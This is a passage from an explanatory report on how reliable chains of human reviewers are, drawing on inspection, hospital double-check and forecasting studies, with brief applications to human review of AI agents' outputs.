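The second reviewer seems to check less carefully when the first is very reliable. Cymek also describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people proofread a document after someone else. They spent less time and missed more errors if their predecessor was highly reliable, but not if the predecessor was less reliable. This is a reasonable way to save effort, since a good predecessor leaves little to find, but it lets errors through when a usually reliable colleague misses more than usual.

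Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, looked for loafing among people who inspect parts for hidden flaws without damaging them. The 84 participants were mostly trainees, with some researchers and instructors. They searched ultrasonic images for spots that stood out from the background, measured each spot's intensity, and reported those above a threshold.

In one experiment, inspectors who believed that somebody else would repeat their work put in as much effort as those who worked alone. In the other, some second inspectors heard that the first inspector was highly experienced. Bertović expected them to put in less effort, but reports that they performed better. Cymek more cautiously writes that the two groups detected flaws equally well.

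The predecessor had found only 66% of the flaws, so every second inspector could see that many had been missed. Seeing this probably mattered more than the predecessor's reputation. Bertović also suggests social compensation, in which people work harder to make up for a weak colleague. Because everyone in this experiment inspected second, it tested the effect of a colleague's reputation but not the effect of going second.

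### A second search for rare targets

Other evidence is more favourable to second reviewers. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, cite two examples. One is a 1986 industrial study by Drury and colleagues, in which two inspectors working independently found more defects than one and kept false rejections at an acceptable level. The other is Cymek's 2024 paper, which reports two new experiments.

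Participants searched grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. The images stayed blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image they searched. A tenth of the 320 images contained targets, 36 in all. A coloured frame warned participants if they spent more than about nine seconds on an image.

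The 60 people in the first experiment worked alone or in blind pairs. A person working alone found 40% of the targets, while a pair found 71% between them, or about 11 more targets. Pairs also raised more false alarms, but only 3.0 over the whole experiment compared with 1.6. Neither partner showed any sign of loafing.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought came from a partner. A script made the marks, marking every target correctly for the first three-quarters of the images and then marking none. In the last quarter, people working alone found 36% of the targets, and pairs found 67%. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either. First inspectors may have taken extra care because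 they expected a colleague to see their marks.

| Task | One person alone | Each member of a pair | Pair, if they miss independently | Pair, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying automated diagnoses (Cymek and colleagues) | 78% | 59% | 83% | 87% |
| Finding rare targets, blind second inspector (Cymek) | 40% | 50% and 46% | 73% | 71% |
| Finding rare targets, second inspector used to seeing marks (Cymek) | 36% | 44% and 34% | 63% | 67% |

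In all three cases, multiplying the individual miss rates gives nearly the correct miss rate for the pair, provided that the individual rates come from people who had a partner. Having a partner changed how much each person checked or found, but didn't make them miss the same things. This suggests that a forecaster should measure a second reviewer's catch rate while they work second, and adjust for shared errors separately.

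Independence is easier to achieve in these tasks than in most real work. The partners never communicated, and the researchers combined their results afterwards. Even in the second search experiment, nobody saw a real partner's marks. The targets were also unlikely to create many shared blind spots. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that people miss most targets in such tasks at random, rather than because they cannot see particular targets.

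If most misses are random, one person looking twice might do nearly as well as two people. Cymek's blind pairs spent a combined 15.3 seconds on each image, versus 8.0 seconds for a person working alone, and no group had one person search for twice as long. The gain may therefore come from the longer search instead of the second person. The experiments had only about 20 people per group, so they could also have missed a modest amount of loafing.

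### Checking after a robot

People may also relax when the first reviewer is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in images of 320 circuit boards. Half of the students worked alone, and the other half believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first and saw its marks. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards but missed five of the 24 defects on the last 80.

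The students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, and those working alone found 4.2. The first group therefore missed 34% of the defects and the second missed 16%, which corresponds to a dependence of about 21% in THERP's formula. A forecast based on people working alone would have predicted about half as many missed defects. The second check still caught two-thirds of what the robot missed.

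The two groups searched about the same area for about the same time and rated their effort about equally. The researchers suspect that people who followed the robot looked at the boards but took in less of what they saw. Onnasch said in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) that the loss tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek cautioned in the same article that only tests with skilled workers in real workplaces can show how large the problem is.

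Loafing is only one possible explanation. Students who followed the robot had gone through 240 boards with no unmarked defects, so they may have missed more because unmarked defects were rare. Students working alone also had 72 defects to practise on. And the researchers advertised the two conditions as separate studies, so the people who signed up for each may have differed from the start.

Anyone who follows a good reviewer will find few faults whichever explanation is right, so the explanation hardly matters for a forecast. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because making people individually accountable could reduce loafing but wouldn't make faults more common.

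### Whether to show the first result

Blind review protects the second reviewer from the first one's influence, but it means doing the whole review twice. The direct evidence slightly favours blind review. According to Cymek, a Dutch breast-screening study found that blind second readings led to slightly more detected cancers, and slightly more false alarms, than readings by someone who knew the first reader's result.

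In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Both kinds of pair did better at matching information than at analysing it, and interruptions made no measurable difference. The study compared two ways of working in pairs, so it doesn't show that either is better than one person working alone.

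Cymek saw no clear difference between the search experiments, with pairs finding 71% of the targets in one and 67% in the other. This is weak evidence that hiding results has no effect, because the experiments used different groups of people and the marks in the second had disappeared before scoring.

Second inspectors who had seen marks also averaged only 0.4 false alarms, compared with 3.8 for first inspectors. That might make informed review attractive where false alarms are expensive. However, the scripted partner never marked anything wrongly, so the experiment can't show whether a second inspector would have corrected a colleague's false alarms.

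Blind review is the better default when a missed fault would have serious consequences, because the main danger of informed review is that second reviewers stop searching when they follow a good colleague. Training may be an exception. Cymek suggests having trainees follow someone who is good but not perfect. The colleague's marks would show them where to look, and finding faults the colleague missed would teach them that their own check matters.

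### Double checks in hospitals

The best evidence from real work comes from hospitals. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

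Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for 94% of these, but only 36 of the checks (about 1% of the doses) were independent. Nearly all the rest were primed, meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than without a complete one, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

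That interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one as large as simple multiplication would predict. If the second nurse had caught half of the errors the first nurse would otherwise have made, the odds of an error would have fallen by at least half. The lower end of the interval corresponds to catching at most about a third. The study can't show whether independent checks work better, because 36 doses are far too few.

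For the other 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses (interval 5% to 46%), and the errors that occurred were potentially less severe. One interpretation is that people check properly when they have a reason to, but not when they are only following a rule.

Selection could also produce this result. A nurse who asks for an optional check may be unusually careful or have more time, and might have made fewer errors anyway. But nurses may also ask for checks on the doses they find hardest, which would hide some of the benefit. The comparison for required checks has a similar problem, because it relies on 231 doses where nurses skipped the check or left it incomplete. If these were mainly simple doses, they would have had few errors in any case. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted their results statistically,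 but they could only adjust for differences that had been recorded.

The evidence that required and optional checks differ is also weaker than it looks. Only one result is statistically significant, but two odds ratios with these intervals would differ by this much about 30% of the time by chance.

A double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Suppose that about 19% of doses would contain an error without a double check, the rate from an overview of other studies. If the benefit of optional checks is real, preventing one error takes a little over two hours of checking. The effect of required checks is smaller and uncertain, and at that size preventing one error would take about six hours. Spending either amount of time could be reasonable for a dangerous drug, but many administration errors are minor.

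Other hospital studies leave it unclear whether double-checking reduces errors. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. Across observational studies, nurses did between about half and nearly all of the double checks that policy required.

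Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies to find out why nurses skip checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available. Nurses also skipped checks that seemed unnecessary. In one interview study, they said they deliberately skipped the check when the risk was low or when they trusted themselves and their colleagues. This makes it more plausible that the skipped checks in the children's hospital were for easier doses.

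Even when people carry out a double check, they can leave out most of it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in Lausanne by Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), 86 pairs of staff from a geriatric department prepared morphine and gave it to a mannequin. The department requires an independent double check for opioids. Assessors looked for seven elements of a proper check, and the median pair did one.

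| Element of the double check | Pairs who did it |
|---|---|
| Check the dose | 48% |
| Check the drug | 30% |
| Speak clearly and aloud | 30% |
| Go back to the original prescription and the drug used | 29% |
| Check the patient's identity | 24% |
| Check the time | 12% |
| Check the route | 9% |

In the exercise, 40% of the pairs failed to notice that the mannequin's wristband didn't match the medical record, and 45% missed the opioid allergy listed in the record. These rates cover everything a pair did, from opening the cabinet to giving the dose, so they don't isolate the second person's contribution. But they do show that having two people present doesn't guarantee that anyone compares the names on the wristband and the record. The staff also knew that the exercise was about safe medication, so they may miss more in ordinary work.

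### Signs that a second check is empty

Signatures are weak evidence that a second reviewer adds anything, since nurses in the children's hospital did most of the required checks but hardly ever did them independently. Watching a few checks is more informative because it shows whether the second person goes back to the original source. Someone who only confirms a colleague's answer can't find an error in how that colleague read the prescription.

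Asking people how hard they tried doesn't help much. In both of Cymek's search experiments, every group rated its own effort at nearly 6 out of 7 or higher on average. People who had seen a partner's marks were somewhat less sure that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

Review time is a better guide, but only for spotting reviews that were too short. If comparing an invoice with an order takes a minute, a second approval after five seconds can't involve a real comparison. A normal review time doesn't show that the review was effective, because the students who followed the robot searched for as long as the others and still missed twice as many defects.

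A second reviewer who almost never rejects anything may be approving by habit, or the first reviewer may be catching nearly every fault. An audit can show which. Suppose a second reviewer stops six faulty invoices in a year, and a random audit suggests that another 14 got past both reviewers. The second reviewer then caught about 30% of the 20 faults that reached them. If the same person catches 70% of faults when reviewing first, a forecast based on that rate would greatly overstate what the second check adds.

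Loafing may not account for the whole drop, because the faults the first reviewer misses tend to be harder to find. To separate the two causes, an organisation can plant similar faults, present a random selection as new items and the rest with a colleague's approval attached, and compare the catch rates. If the drop is as large as the one in the robot experiment, from 84% to 66%, an 80% chance of a significant result requires roughly 90 faults in each condition. Pooling results from several reviewers makes that number easier to reach.

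### Remedies that researchers have tested

Individual feedback has the best experimental support. In the control-room experiments, just expecting it restored people's effort. But those sessions were short, and nobody has shown that the effect would last for months if the promised feedback were rare or uninformative. To give useful feedback, an organisation needs to know which faults each reviewer missed, which usually requires seeding cases with known faults. Feedback on the team's combined result wouldn't have the same effect, because people loafed when they expected only the team's performance to count.

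The chemical-checking, rail and breast-screening studies also give some support for hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer. This is easy when reviewers work on screen, since the software can withhold the result until the second person has answered. It is harder on a ward, where the second nurse has to come over and the colleague who prepared the dose is standing there. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, and hiding the result wouldn't remove that problem if they know who prepared the dose.

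Hospitals have mostly tried to get nurses to do more of the required checks. Only four studies in Zhao and colleagues' review tested ways to do this, which included written reminders, teaching with feedback, and barcode systems that record whether a check took place. These measures improved adherence, but the evaluations were inconsistent. Higher adherence may also achieve little by itself, since the nurses Westbrook and colleagues observed already did 94% of the required checks.

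There is even less evidence that training improves checking. After the Lausanne exercise, the share of staff who rated their own knowledge of safe checking as high rose from 22% to 79%. Hannou and colleagues call the training effective, but they didn't test whether anyone checked better afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving mandatory double checks for higher-risk situations and providing the staff and space to do them properly. Based on the timings from the children's hospital, double-checking 1,000 doses takes a ward about 107 hours. If the ward double-checked only the 200 most dangerous doses, it could spend three times as long on each check and still save more than 40 hours. None of these studies tested whether longer checks would catch more errors.

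## Forecasting a whole chain and testing the forecast

Once an organisation has tested its reviewers, ideally at work and in their usual places in the chain, it can combine the results into a forecast. Suppose five people each check a different part of loan applications: identity, income, the property's value, the contract and the payment details. Each person was tested on 40 seeded faults of the kind they look for, and they caught 39, 38, 38, 37 and 30.

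Multiplying the five catch rates gives 61%. Using the average rate of 91% for all five people gives 62%, so the differences between them hardly affect the result.

### What the 61% refers to

The 61% is the probability that all five people catch a fault when each has one to find. This requires an application with five faults, which is rare in ordinary work.

The same test results lead to very different figures for other events. If an application has a single fault, and the five kinds are equally common, someone catches it 91% of the time, because only one person is looking for it. For an ordinary application, the forecaster also needs to know the prevalence of each fault and each person's false rejection rate. Suppose each kind of fault occurs independently in 2% of applications, and each person wrongly rejects 3% of the applications that don't have the fault they check for. All five people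 then do their step correctly 85% of the time. Nearly all the failures are wrong rejections, and without those the figure would be 99%.

### The margin of error

Each person judged only 40 faults, so the 61% is uncertain. Logarithms make the uncertainty easier to calculate, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the separate logarithms. A small error in a rate *p* changes ln *p* by roughly that error divided by *p*. The variance of a rate measured on *n* faults is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so dividing it by *p*² gives the variance of the logarithm. For someone who catches *y* faults out of *n*, this is

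variance of ln *p* ≈ (1 − *p*)/(*np*) = 1/*y* − 1/*n*.

Statisticians call this the delta method, and *Quantifying Treatment Effects* (2024) uses the same formula to compare success rates under two medical treatments. Because the five tests were separate, their variances add up:

1/39 + 1/38 + 1/38 + 1/37 + 1/30 − 5/40 = 0.0136.

The square root is 0.117, and 1.96 times that is 0.229. Dividing and multiplying 61% by e^0.229 gives a 95% interval of 49% to 77%.

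The weakest person accounts for about 60% of that variance. Testing this person on another 120 faults would narrow the interval to about 52–72% if their catch rate stayed the same. Splitting those 120 faults among the other four would narrow it only to 50–75%.

The interval accounts for chance variation in the test results but not for dependence between the five people. Even if the five rates were exactly right, the answer could be anywhere from 55%, if no two people ever fail on the same application, to 75%, if the others fail only when the weakest person does.

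The delta method is also unreliable for short tests and high scores. *Transform-Resampled Double Bootstrap Percentile with Applications in System Reliability Assessment* (2025) points out that it uses a symmetric, unbounded curve for a quantity that is bounded and usually skewed. Working with logarithms keeps the lower end of the interval above zero, but the upper end can still exceed 100%, as it does for two people who each catch 19 of 20 faults (104%). Someone with a perfect score adds nothing to the variance, as if their catch rate were known to be 100%.

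Leemis (2006), in *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping*, found a similar problem with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated random samples from the test results. If a component has passed every test, every sample contains only passes, so two passes out of two count for as much as 100 out of 100.

When nobody has made an error, a chain's lower limit can be higher than the product of each person's lower limit. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives the example of two components that must both work, one of which passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. Multiplying their separate lower limits gives 42% at 90% confidence. Li instead finds the lowest system reliability that would still leave a 10% chance of such perfect results. In the worst case, all the unreliability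 is in the component with fewer tests, so the limit is 0.1^(1/6), or 68%.

By the same reasoning, the earlier lower limit of 90% for five people who each made no errors in 30 tests holds even if they are not equally reliable. The probability of five perfect scores is the chain's reliability raised to the power of 30, however the chance of error is divided among the people, so the lower limit at 95% confidence is still 0.05^(1/30), or 90%.

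### Priors for a product

A forecaster can also combine each person's test result with a prior, which describes what catch rates seemed plausible before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. In effect, it adds one catch and one miss to each score, so 39 out of 40 becomes 40 out of 42. The loan checkers' five estimates each fall by at most 2.3 percentage points, but the forecast for the chain falls from 61% to 55% because the five small reductions compound.

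Uniform priors are a strong and pessimistic assumption for a chain. They give each person an average catch rate of 50% before any testing, and so give a chain of five an average success rate of 3%. *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers, describes the uniform prior as the choice of someone who knows absolutely nothing about a component. It adds that reliability studies don't choose priors consistently.

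Leemis also calls the uniform prior overly pessimistic. In one example, three components had passed 21 of 23, 27 of 28 and 82 of 84 tests, and the lower limit for the system was 74.6%. Leemis then changed the second result to 28 of 28 and gave that component a uniform prior, which raised the limit only to 74.8%. With a prior fitted to four earlier tests of the same component, the limit was 76.3%.

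Halverson (1973), in *Selection of Prior Distributions for Bayesian Reliability Assessment*, worked in the opposite direction, looking for component priors that would give the whole system a roughly uniform prior. For the five loan checkers, matching the chain's prior to the mean and variance of a uniform prior means adding about 1.3 catches and 0.2 misses to each checker's score, and the forecast stays at 61%. Halverson found such priors awkward to interpret. He treated a uniform prior, which adds one catch and one miss, as no experience, so a prior that adds less than one miss represents a negative number of past failures, although the calculation still works.

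A prior fitted to the reviewers' colleagues is easier to justify, and it applies the same shrinkage used for individual test scores. If a larger pool has an average catch rate of 91% and a skill spread of five percentage points, the matching prior adds about 29 catches and three misses to each reviewer's score. The best reviewer's estimate falls from 97.5% to 94.6% and the weakest reviewer's rises from 75% to 82%, but these changes nearly cancel out, and the forecast for the chain is 62%.

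The pool should include only people who do the same kind of check, because a score of 75% may be normal for a harder check.

Philipson (2008), in *The "Bayesian Anomaly" and Its Practical Mitigation*, shows that the same priors and data can also give two different failure probabilities for a system whose parts must all work. The analyst can update the estimate for each part and then combine the results, or combine the priors first and then update the estimate for the whole system. An organisation with results for both the parts and the whole should choose its method before it sees which gives the more convenient forecast.

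### Placing faults at the start of the chain

An organisation can test a forecast by placing faults at the start of the chain and counting how many reach the end. Suppose two checkers look for the same faults, and each missed 20% when tested separately. If their errors were independent, about four of 100 seeded faults would escape both, but in the test 12 do. If the true escape rate were 4%, 12 or more faults would escape in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests.

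If the first checker missed 20 of the 100 faults, the second missed 12 of those 20, or 60%, instead of 20%. In the formula from THERP, that implies a degree of dependence of

(0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 50%.

This estimate rests on only 20 faults, so the interval for the second checker's miss rate runs from 39% to 78%, and the degree of dependence could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. The test also doesn't show whether the dependence comes from hard faults, a colleague's influence or reduced effort.

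To test the five loan checkers this way, the organisation needs applications with five faults, one for each checker. If a rejection normally ends the process, the organisation must correct the fault that led to it and send the application on, or the later checkers will never see it.

Forty such applications require 200 reviews, as many as testing the five people on 40 faults each. The precision is also similar. If true chain success is 61%, the direct test has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, while the interval calculated from separate tests extends about 14 points either way on average. The direct test doesn't assume independence, and it also gives each person's catch rate if the organisation records every verdict. Its main weakness is that reviewers may recognise an application with five faults as a test.

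A modest difference between the two results can arise by chance, so it doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong. If the chain handled only 18 of the 40 applications correctly, its 45% would be well below 61%, but a gap at least that big arises by chance about 13% of the time.

### Assuming that human review works

Organisations that haven't tested their reviewers sometimes assume a success rate. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how much this assumption can matter. They tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system reported its confidence in each answer. They accepted answers above a confidence threshold without review and assigned the rest to human review.

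Let *r* be the share of cases that go to review, *a* the share of the remaining cases that the AI gets right, and *h* the probability that review produces the right answer. Then

reliability = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rh*.

No clinician reviewed the cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed *h* was 0.90, then repeated the analysis with other values. Lowering *h* to 0.80 raised the average share of cases sent to review from 53% to 76% across 31 reliability targets and all 16 systems. At 0.80, every case went to review in 311 of the 496 combinations of target and system, and the highest target that any system met while handling some cases alone was 77.5%. At 0.90, at least one system met the 85% target, the highest they tried, while handling some cases alone.

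Less accurate reviewers have to review more cases to meet the same reliability target, because each review improves reliability less. Suppose an AI system is right on 75% of the cases it handles alone, regardless of which cases those are, and the target is 78%. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time need to review a fifth of cases, while those who are right 80% of the time need to review three-fifths.

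Even 0.80 could be optimistic, because reviewers get the cases in which the AI was least confident, and Chatrath and colleagues note that these may be systematically harder. An organisation can copy their break-even calculation to find the lowest *h* that still meets the target, instead of relying on one assumed value. For a target of 76%, the break-even value was 66% for GPT-5.5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The arrangement with GPT-5.6-Luna would miss the target if reviewers were even slightly worse than assumed.

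The same calculation applies to the loan checkers. The four best have a combined success rate of 81%, so the fifth would have to catch at least 86% of faults for the chain to reach a target of 70%. That person scored 75%.

To avoid choosing and testing an arrangement on the same data, Chatrath and colleagues set each confidence threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A threshold passed if the lower limit for reliability on the second half reached the target. Thresholds that only just met the target on the first half passed 46% of the time. Aiming five percentage points above the target raised the pass rate to 95%. Picking the five best scorers from a large pool creates a similar problem because some of them were lucky, so they should be tested again before anyone forecasts how they will do.

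### Why intuition is too optimistic

People who estimate without calculating tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. Their choices implied that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to the probability of its individual events, so they overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

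In a review chain, the first of these errors would make people too confident that five different steps will all go right. The second would make them underrate another reviewer who checks for the same faults, although overlooking the dependence between the two reviewers' checks would push them to overrate that reviewer.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether experience helps. In their first experiment, 29 students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box or particular kinds from two boxes. On average, their estimates were three or four percentage points too high for one box and 17 or 18 points too high for two. Seeing more draws made them better at ranking the pairs by probability but did not reduce their overestimation.

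Most students' answers fitted a weighted average better than multiplication. If one event has a probability of 95% and the other 80%, giving the lower figure four-fifths of the weight produces 83%, while multiplying them gives the correct answer, 76%. A weighted average can never be lower than the probability of the least likely event, so someone who used it for the loan checkers would never estimate the chain's chance of success at below 75%.

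Writing down the separate probabilities reduces the overestimate. In a second experiment with 41 students, those working from memory overestimated the pairs by 20 points on average, while those who could see their own estimates for the single boxes overestimated the pairs by eight. The students judged only two independent events at a time, so the overestimate could be different for a longer chain or one with dependent errors.

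*The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) found that people use different strategies in different situations, which is another reason not to correct everyone's guesses by a fixed amount. Evidence is also scarce for rare events, such as two good checkers missing the same fault. *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) found 272 articles with experiments on probability estimates, but only 37 had well-reported data, and almost none of the data concerned events with a probability below 10%.

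The best-known example of this kind of error involves Linda, who is described as a politically active philosophy graduate. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated the experiment. On a six-point scale, people rated the chance that Linda was a bank teller at 2.4 on average and the chance that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement at 3.4, although the second can't be more likely than the first. This is weaker evidence about review chains than the experiments with marbles, because the description makes Linda sound like a feminist.

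A calculated forecast can also be too low. A forecaster who is reluctant to give any step more than 95% will put a ten-step chain at 60% or less, even if its steps are nearly perfect. The forecast will also be too low if the forecaster forgets to estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps went right, since their success is often evidence that the later ones will succeed too.

### Scoring forecasts

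Nilsson and colleagues based a bonus in their first experiment on a quadratic scoring rule, which rewards people for stating what they really believe. The Brier score works in the same way. It counts each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and averages the squared errors:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)².

Lower scores are better. If someone gives the same forecast *f* every time and the event happens in a share *o* of cases, the score is

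*o*(1 − *o*) + (*f* − *o*)².

The first part arises because individual cases are unpredictable, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. Suppose the loan chain catches every fault in 24 of 40 seeded applications. A forecast of 61% scores 0.240, while a manager's guess of 80% scores 0.280. Always answering 50% scores 0.250, which is better than the manager's score.

Forty results aren't enough to show reliably that the 61% forecast is better, because luck also affects the scores. If the true rate is 60%, a test needs about 170 results to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between the 61% and 80% forecasts.

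The score also rewards forecasters who can tell easy items from hard ones. Suppose half of all applications are simple and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest are complex and succeed 40% of the time. Forecasting 65% for everything is right on average and scores 0.228. Forecasting 90% for the simple applications and 40% for the complex ones improves the score to 0.165.

The Brier score is much less useful for escapes, because squared errors are small when both the forecast and the true rate are low. In the test where 12 of 100 faults escaped two checkers, the forecast of 4% scores 0.112, close to the 0.106 of a perfect 12% forecast, even though it predicted only a third of the escapes. Comparing the number of escapes with the number predicted is a better test.

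Scoring a forecast requires known outcomes from seeded cases or an audit. If an organisation counts every approved item as a success, it will reward the most optimistic forecaster.

### When to measure again

Chatrath and colleagues explain which changes to an AI system or its use require new tests, and the same rules work for a review chain. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the organisation can recalculate from existing results. If the definition of a fault changes, it can rescore old verdicts, provided the records contain everything the new definition depends on. If the people, the tools or the mix of items changes, it needs to run new tests.

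Performance can also decline without any obvious change, so seeding a few items regularly is worthwhile. Suppose the lender sends 20 applications with five faults each through the chain every month. If chain success is still 61%, all five people will succeed on about 12 applications in an average month, and the count will fall below eight in only about one month in 60. The lender could therefore retest everyone whenever it does.

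That rule causes few false alarms but is slow to detect a decline. If chain success fell to 45%, the count would drop below eight in only about a quarter of months, so the lender would take four months on average to notice. Adding up several months of results would make a lasting decline easier to detect.

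## Choosing the number of reviewers, their places and the decision rule

If a chain's predicted reliability is below the target, the organisation can train or replace a reviewer, add a check that corrects mistakes, add more reviewers, or change how many must approve.

### The weakest step

When everyone does a different job, a gain in one person's reliability raises chain success by that gain multiplied by the reliability of each of the others. This product is largest when it leaves out the least reliable person, so an equal gain helps most at the weakest step. The five loan checkers had catch rates from 75% to 97.5%, and their forecast chain success was 61%. Raising the weakest checker's catch rate by two percentage points would add 1.6 points to the forecast, compared with 1.3 points for the same gain by the best checker.

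That difference is small. A better reason to start with the weakest checker is room to improve, since the best checker can gain only 2.5 points. Halving the weakest checker's misses raises chain success to 71%, compared with 62% for halving the best checker's misses. However, the weakest step isn't always the easiest to improve, since it may be weak only because the work is hard.

When two reviewers check the same work and their errors are independent, cutting a miss rate by a given number of percentage points helps more if the better reviewer improves. If one misses 5% of faults and the other 35%, 1.75% of faults get past both. A two-point cut in the better reviewer's miss rate lowers this to 1.05%, while the same cut in the other's lowers it only to 1.65%. But the better reviewer would have to eliminate 40% of their misses to achieve that cut, which could be very hard. Halving either reviewer's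 miss rate halves the share of faults that get past both, so it makes sense to halve whichever is easier.

### Checks that lead to repair

A checker can also send work back for correction instead of rejecting it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the effect on a single step. It was written for AI agents, but it applies equally to people:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

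Here *p* is the probability that the step is right before the check, and *p*′ is the probability that it is right afterwards. The catch rate is *c*, and *r* is the share of caught errors that somebody then repairs. The false rejection rate is *f*, and *b* is the share of false rejections in which the "correction" spoils the work. The first term covers correct work that survives the check, and the second covers errors that are caught and repaired.

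Suppose a step is right 95% of the time, the checker catches 80% of errors, and 90% of the caught errors get repaired. The checker also flags 10% of correct work, and a tenth of those flags lead to damage. Then *p*′, the probability that the step is right after the check, is 0.9405 + 0.036 = 0.9765. With such a check at every step, a ten-step chain succeeds 79% of the time, compared with 60% without checks.

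The check does harm when *pfb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*cr*, because it then spoils more work than it repairs. Rearranging gives the highest reliability at which it still helps:

*p* = *cr*/(*cr* + *fb*).

In the example this limit is 98.6%, so the same checker would improve a step that is right 95% of the time but slightly worsen one that is right 99% of the time. The limit is lower for stricter checkers. With a catch rate of 85%, a false rejection rate of 35% and the same *r* and *b*, it is 95.6%. Adding such a checker to each of ten steps that are 99% reliable would lower chain success from 90% to 69%. Having someone confirm each flag before changing anything would help by reducing *b*. A cut from 10% to 1% would raise the stricter checkers' limit to 99.5%.

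Dastidar measured most of these quantities for Leni, an AI business analyst that Dastidar's company sells. After Leni edited a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculated it and a small AI model compared the results with the task. Across 397 tasks, 40 spreadsheets contained errors. The checker flagged eight of them, a catch rate of 20%, and Leni repaired six of those eight, a repair rate of 75%. The checker raised no false alarms on the 357 correct spreadsheets.

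The check raised no false alarms, so it could do no harm, but it increased the share of correct spreadsheets by only 1.5 percentage points. The whole system scored 11 points higher than the underlying AI model, and nearly all of that gain came from other features, such as its instructions and tools.

Figures like these also show which step to improve. Dastidar calculates that better detection could add up to eight points, and better repair at most half a point. The eight points assume that Leni would repair every newly caught error. At its current repair rate, perfect detection would add six.

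### Where to put a check

An organisation that can't afford a check at every step has to choose where to check. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems* models this choice for a production line and minimises the cost per good unit accepted by the customer.

Suppose work takes three stages of an hour each, and each stage spoils 10% of items. One check catches 80% of faulty items with no false alarms, and the organisation scraps whatever the checker rejects. Out of 100 items, about 73 come out sound wherever the check is placed. A check after the first stage stops eight faulty items and saves 16 hours of later work, but 19 faulty items reach the customer. A check after the last stage saves no work but lets only about five faulty items through. The late check is better unless preventing an escaped fault is worth less than about 70 minutes of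 work.

An early check makes more sense when the later stages are expensive or when they hide the fault, as plaster hides wiring.

If all reviewers must approve an item and each sees only what the previous one passed, their order affects how much time they spend in total. It doesn't affect which items get through, provided that it doesn't change how carefully they check. The total is lowest when reviewers are arranged in increasing order of the time they take per item divided by the share of items they reject. For example, one reviewer takes two minutes per item and rejects 10%, and another takes 20 minutes and rejects 15%. Reviewing takes an average of 20 minutes per item if the quick reviewer goes first and nearly 22 if the slow one does.

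### How many approvals to require

In See's tests, nuclear weapons inspectors caught 85% of defective parts and wrongly rejected 35% of good ones. If three reviewers with these error rates make independent errors, the results depend heavily on how many of them must approve.

| Rule | Faulty items passed | Sound items passed | Reviews per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 15% | 65% | 1 |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.3% | 27% | 2.1 |
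| Three reviewers, majority decides | 6% | 72% | 2.5 |
| Three reviewers, one approval is enough | 39% | 96% | 1.5 |

(The last column assumes that 1% of items are faulty and that reviewers work in turn, stopping once the outcome is certain.)

A majority vote of three reviewers makes fewer errors than one reviewer on both kinds of item, but takes about two and a half times the work. Choosing among the three-person rules requires knowing how much worse an escape is than a wrong rejection.

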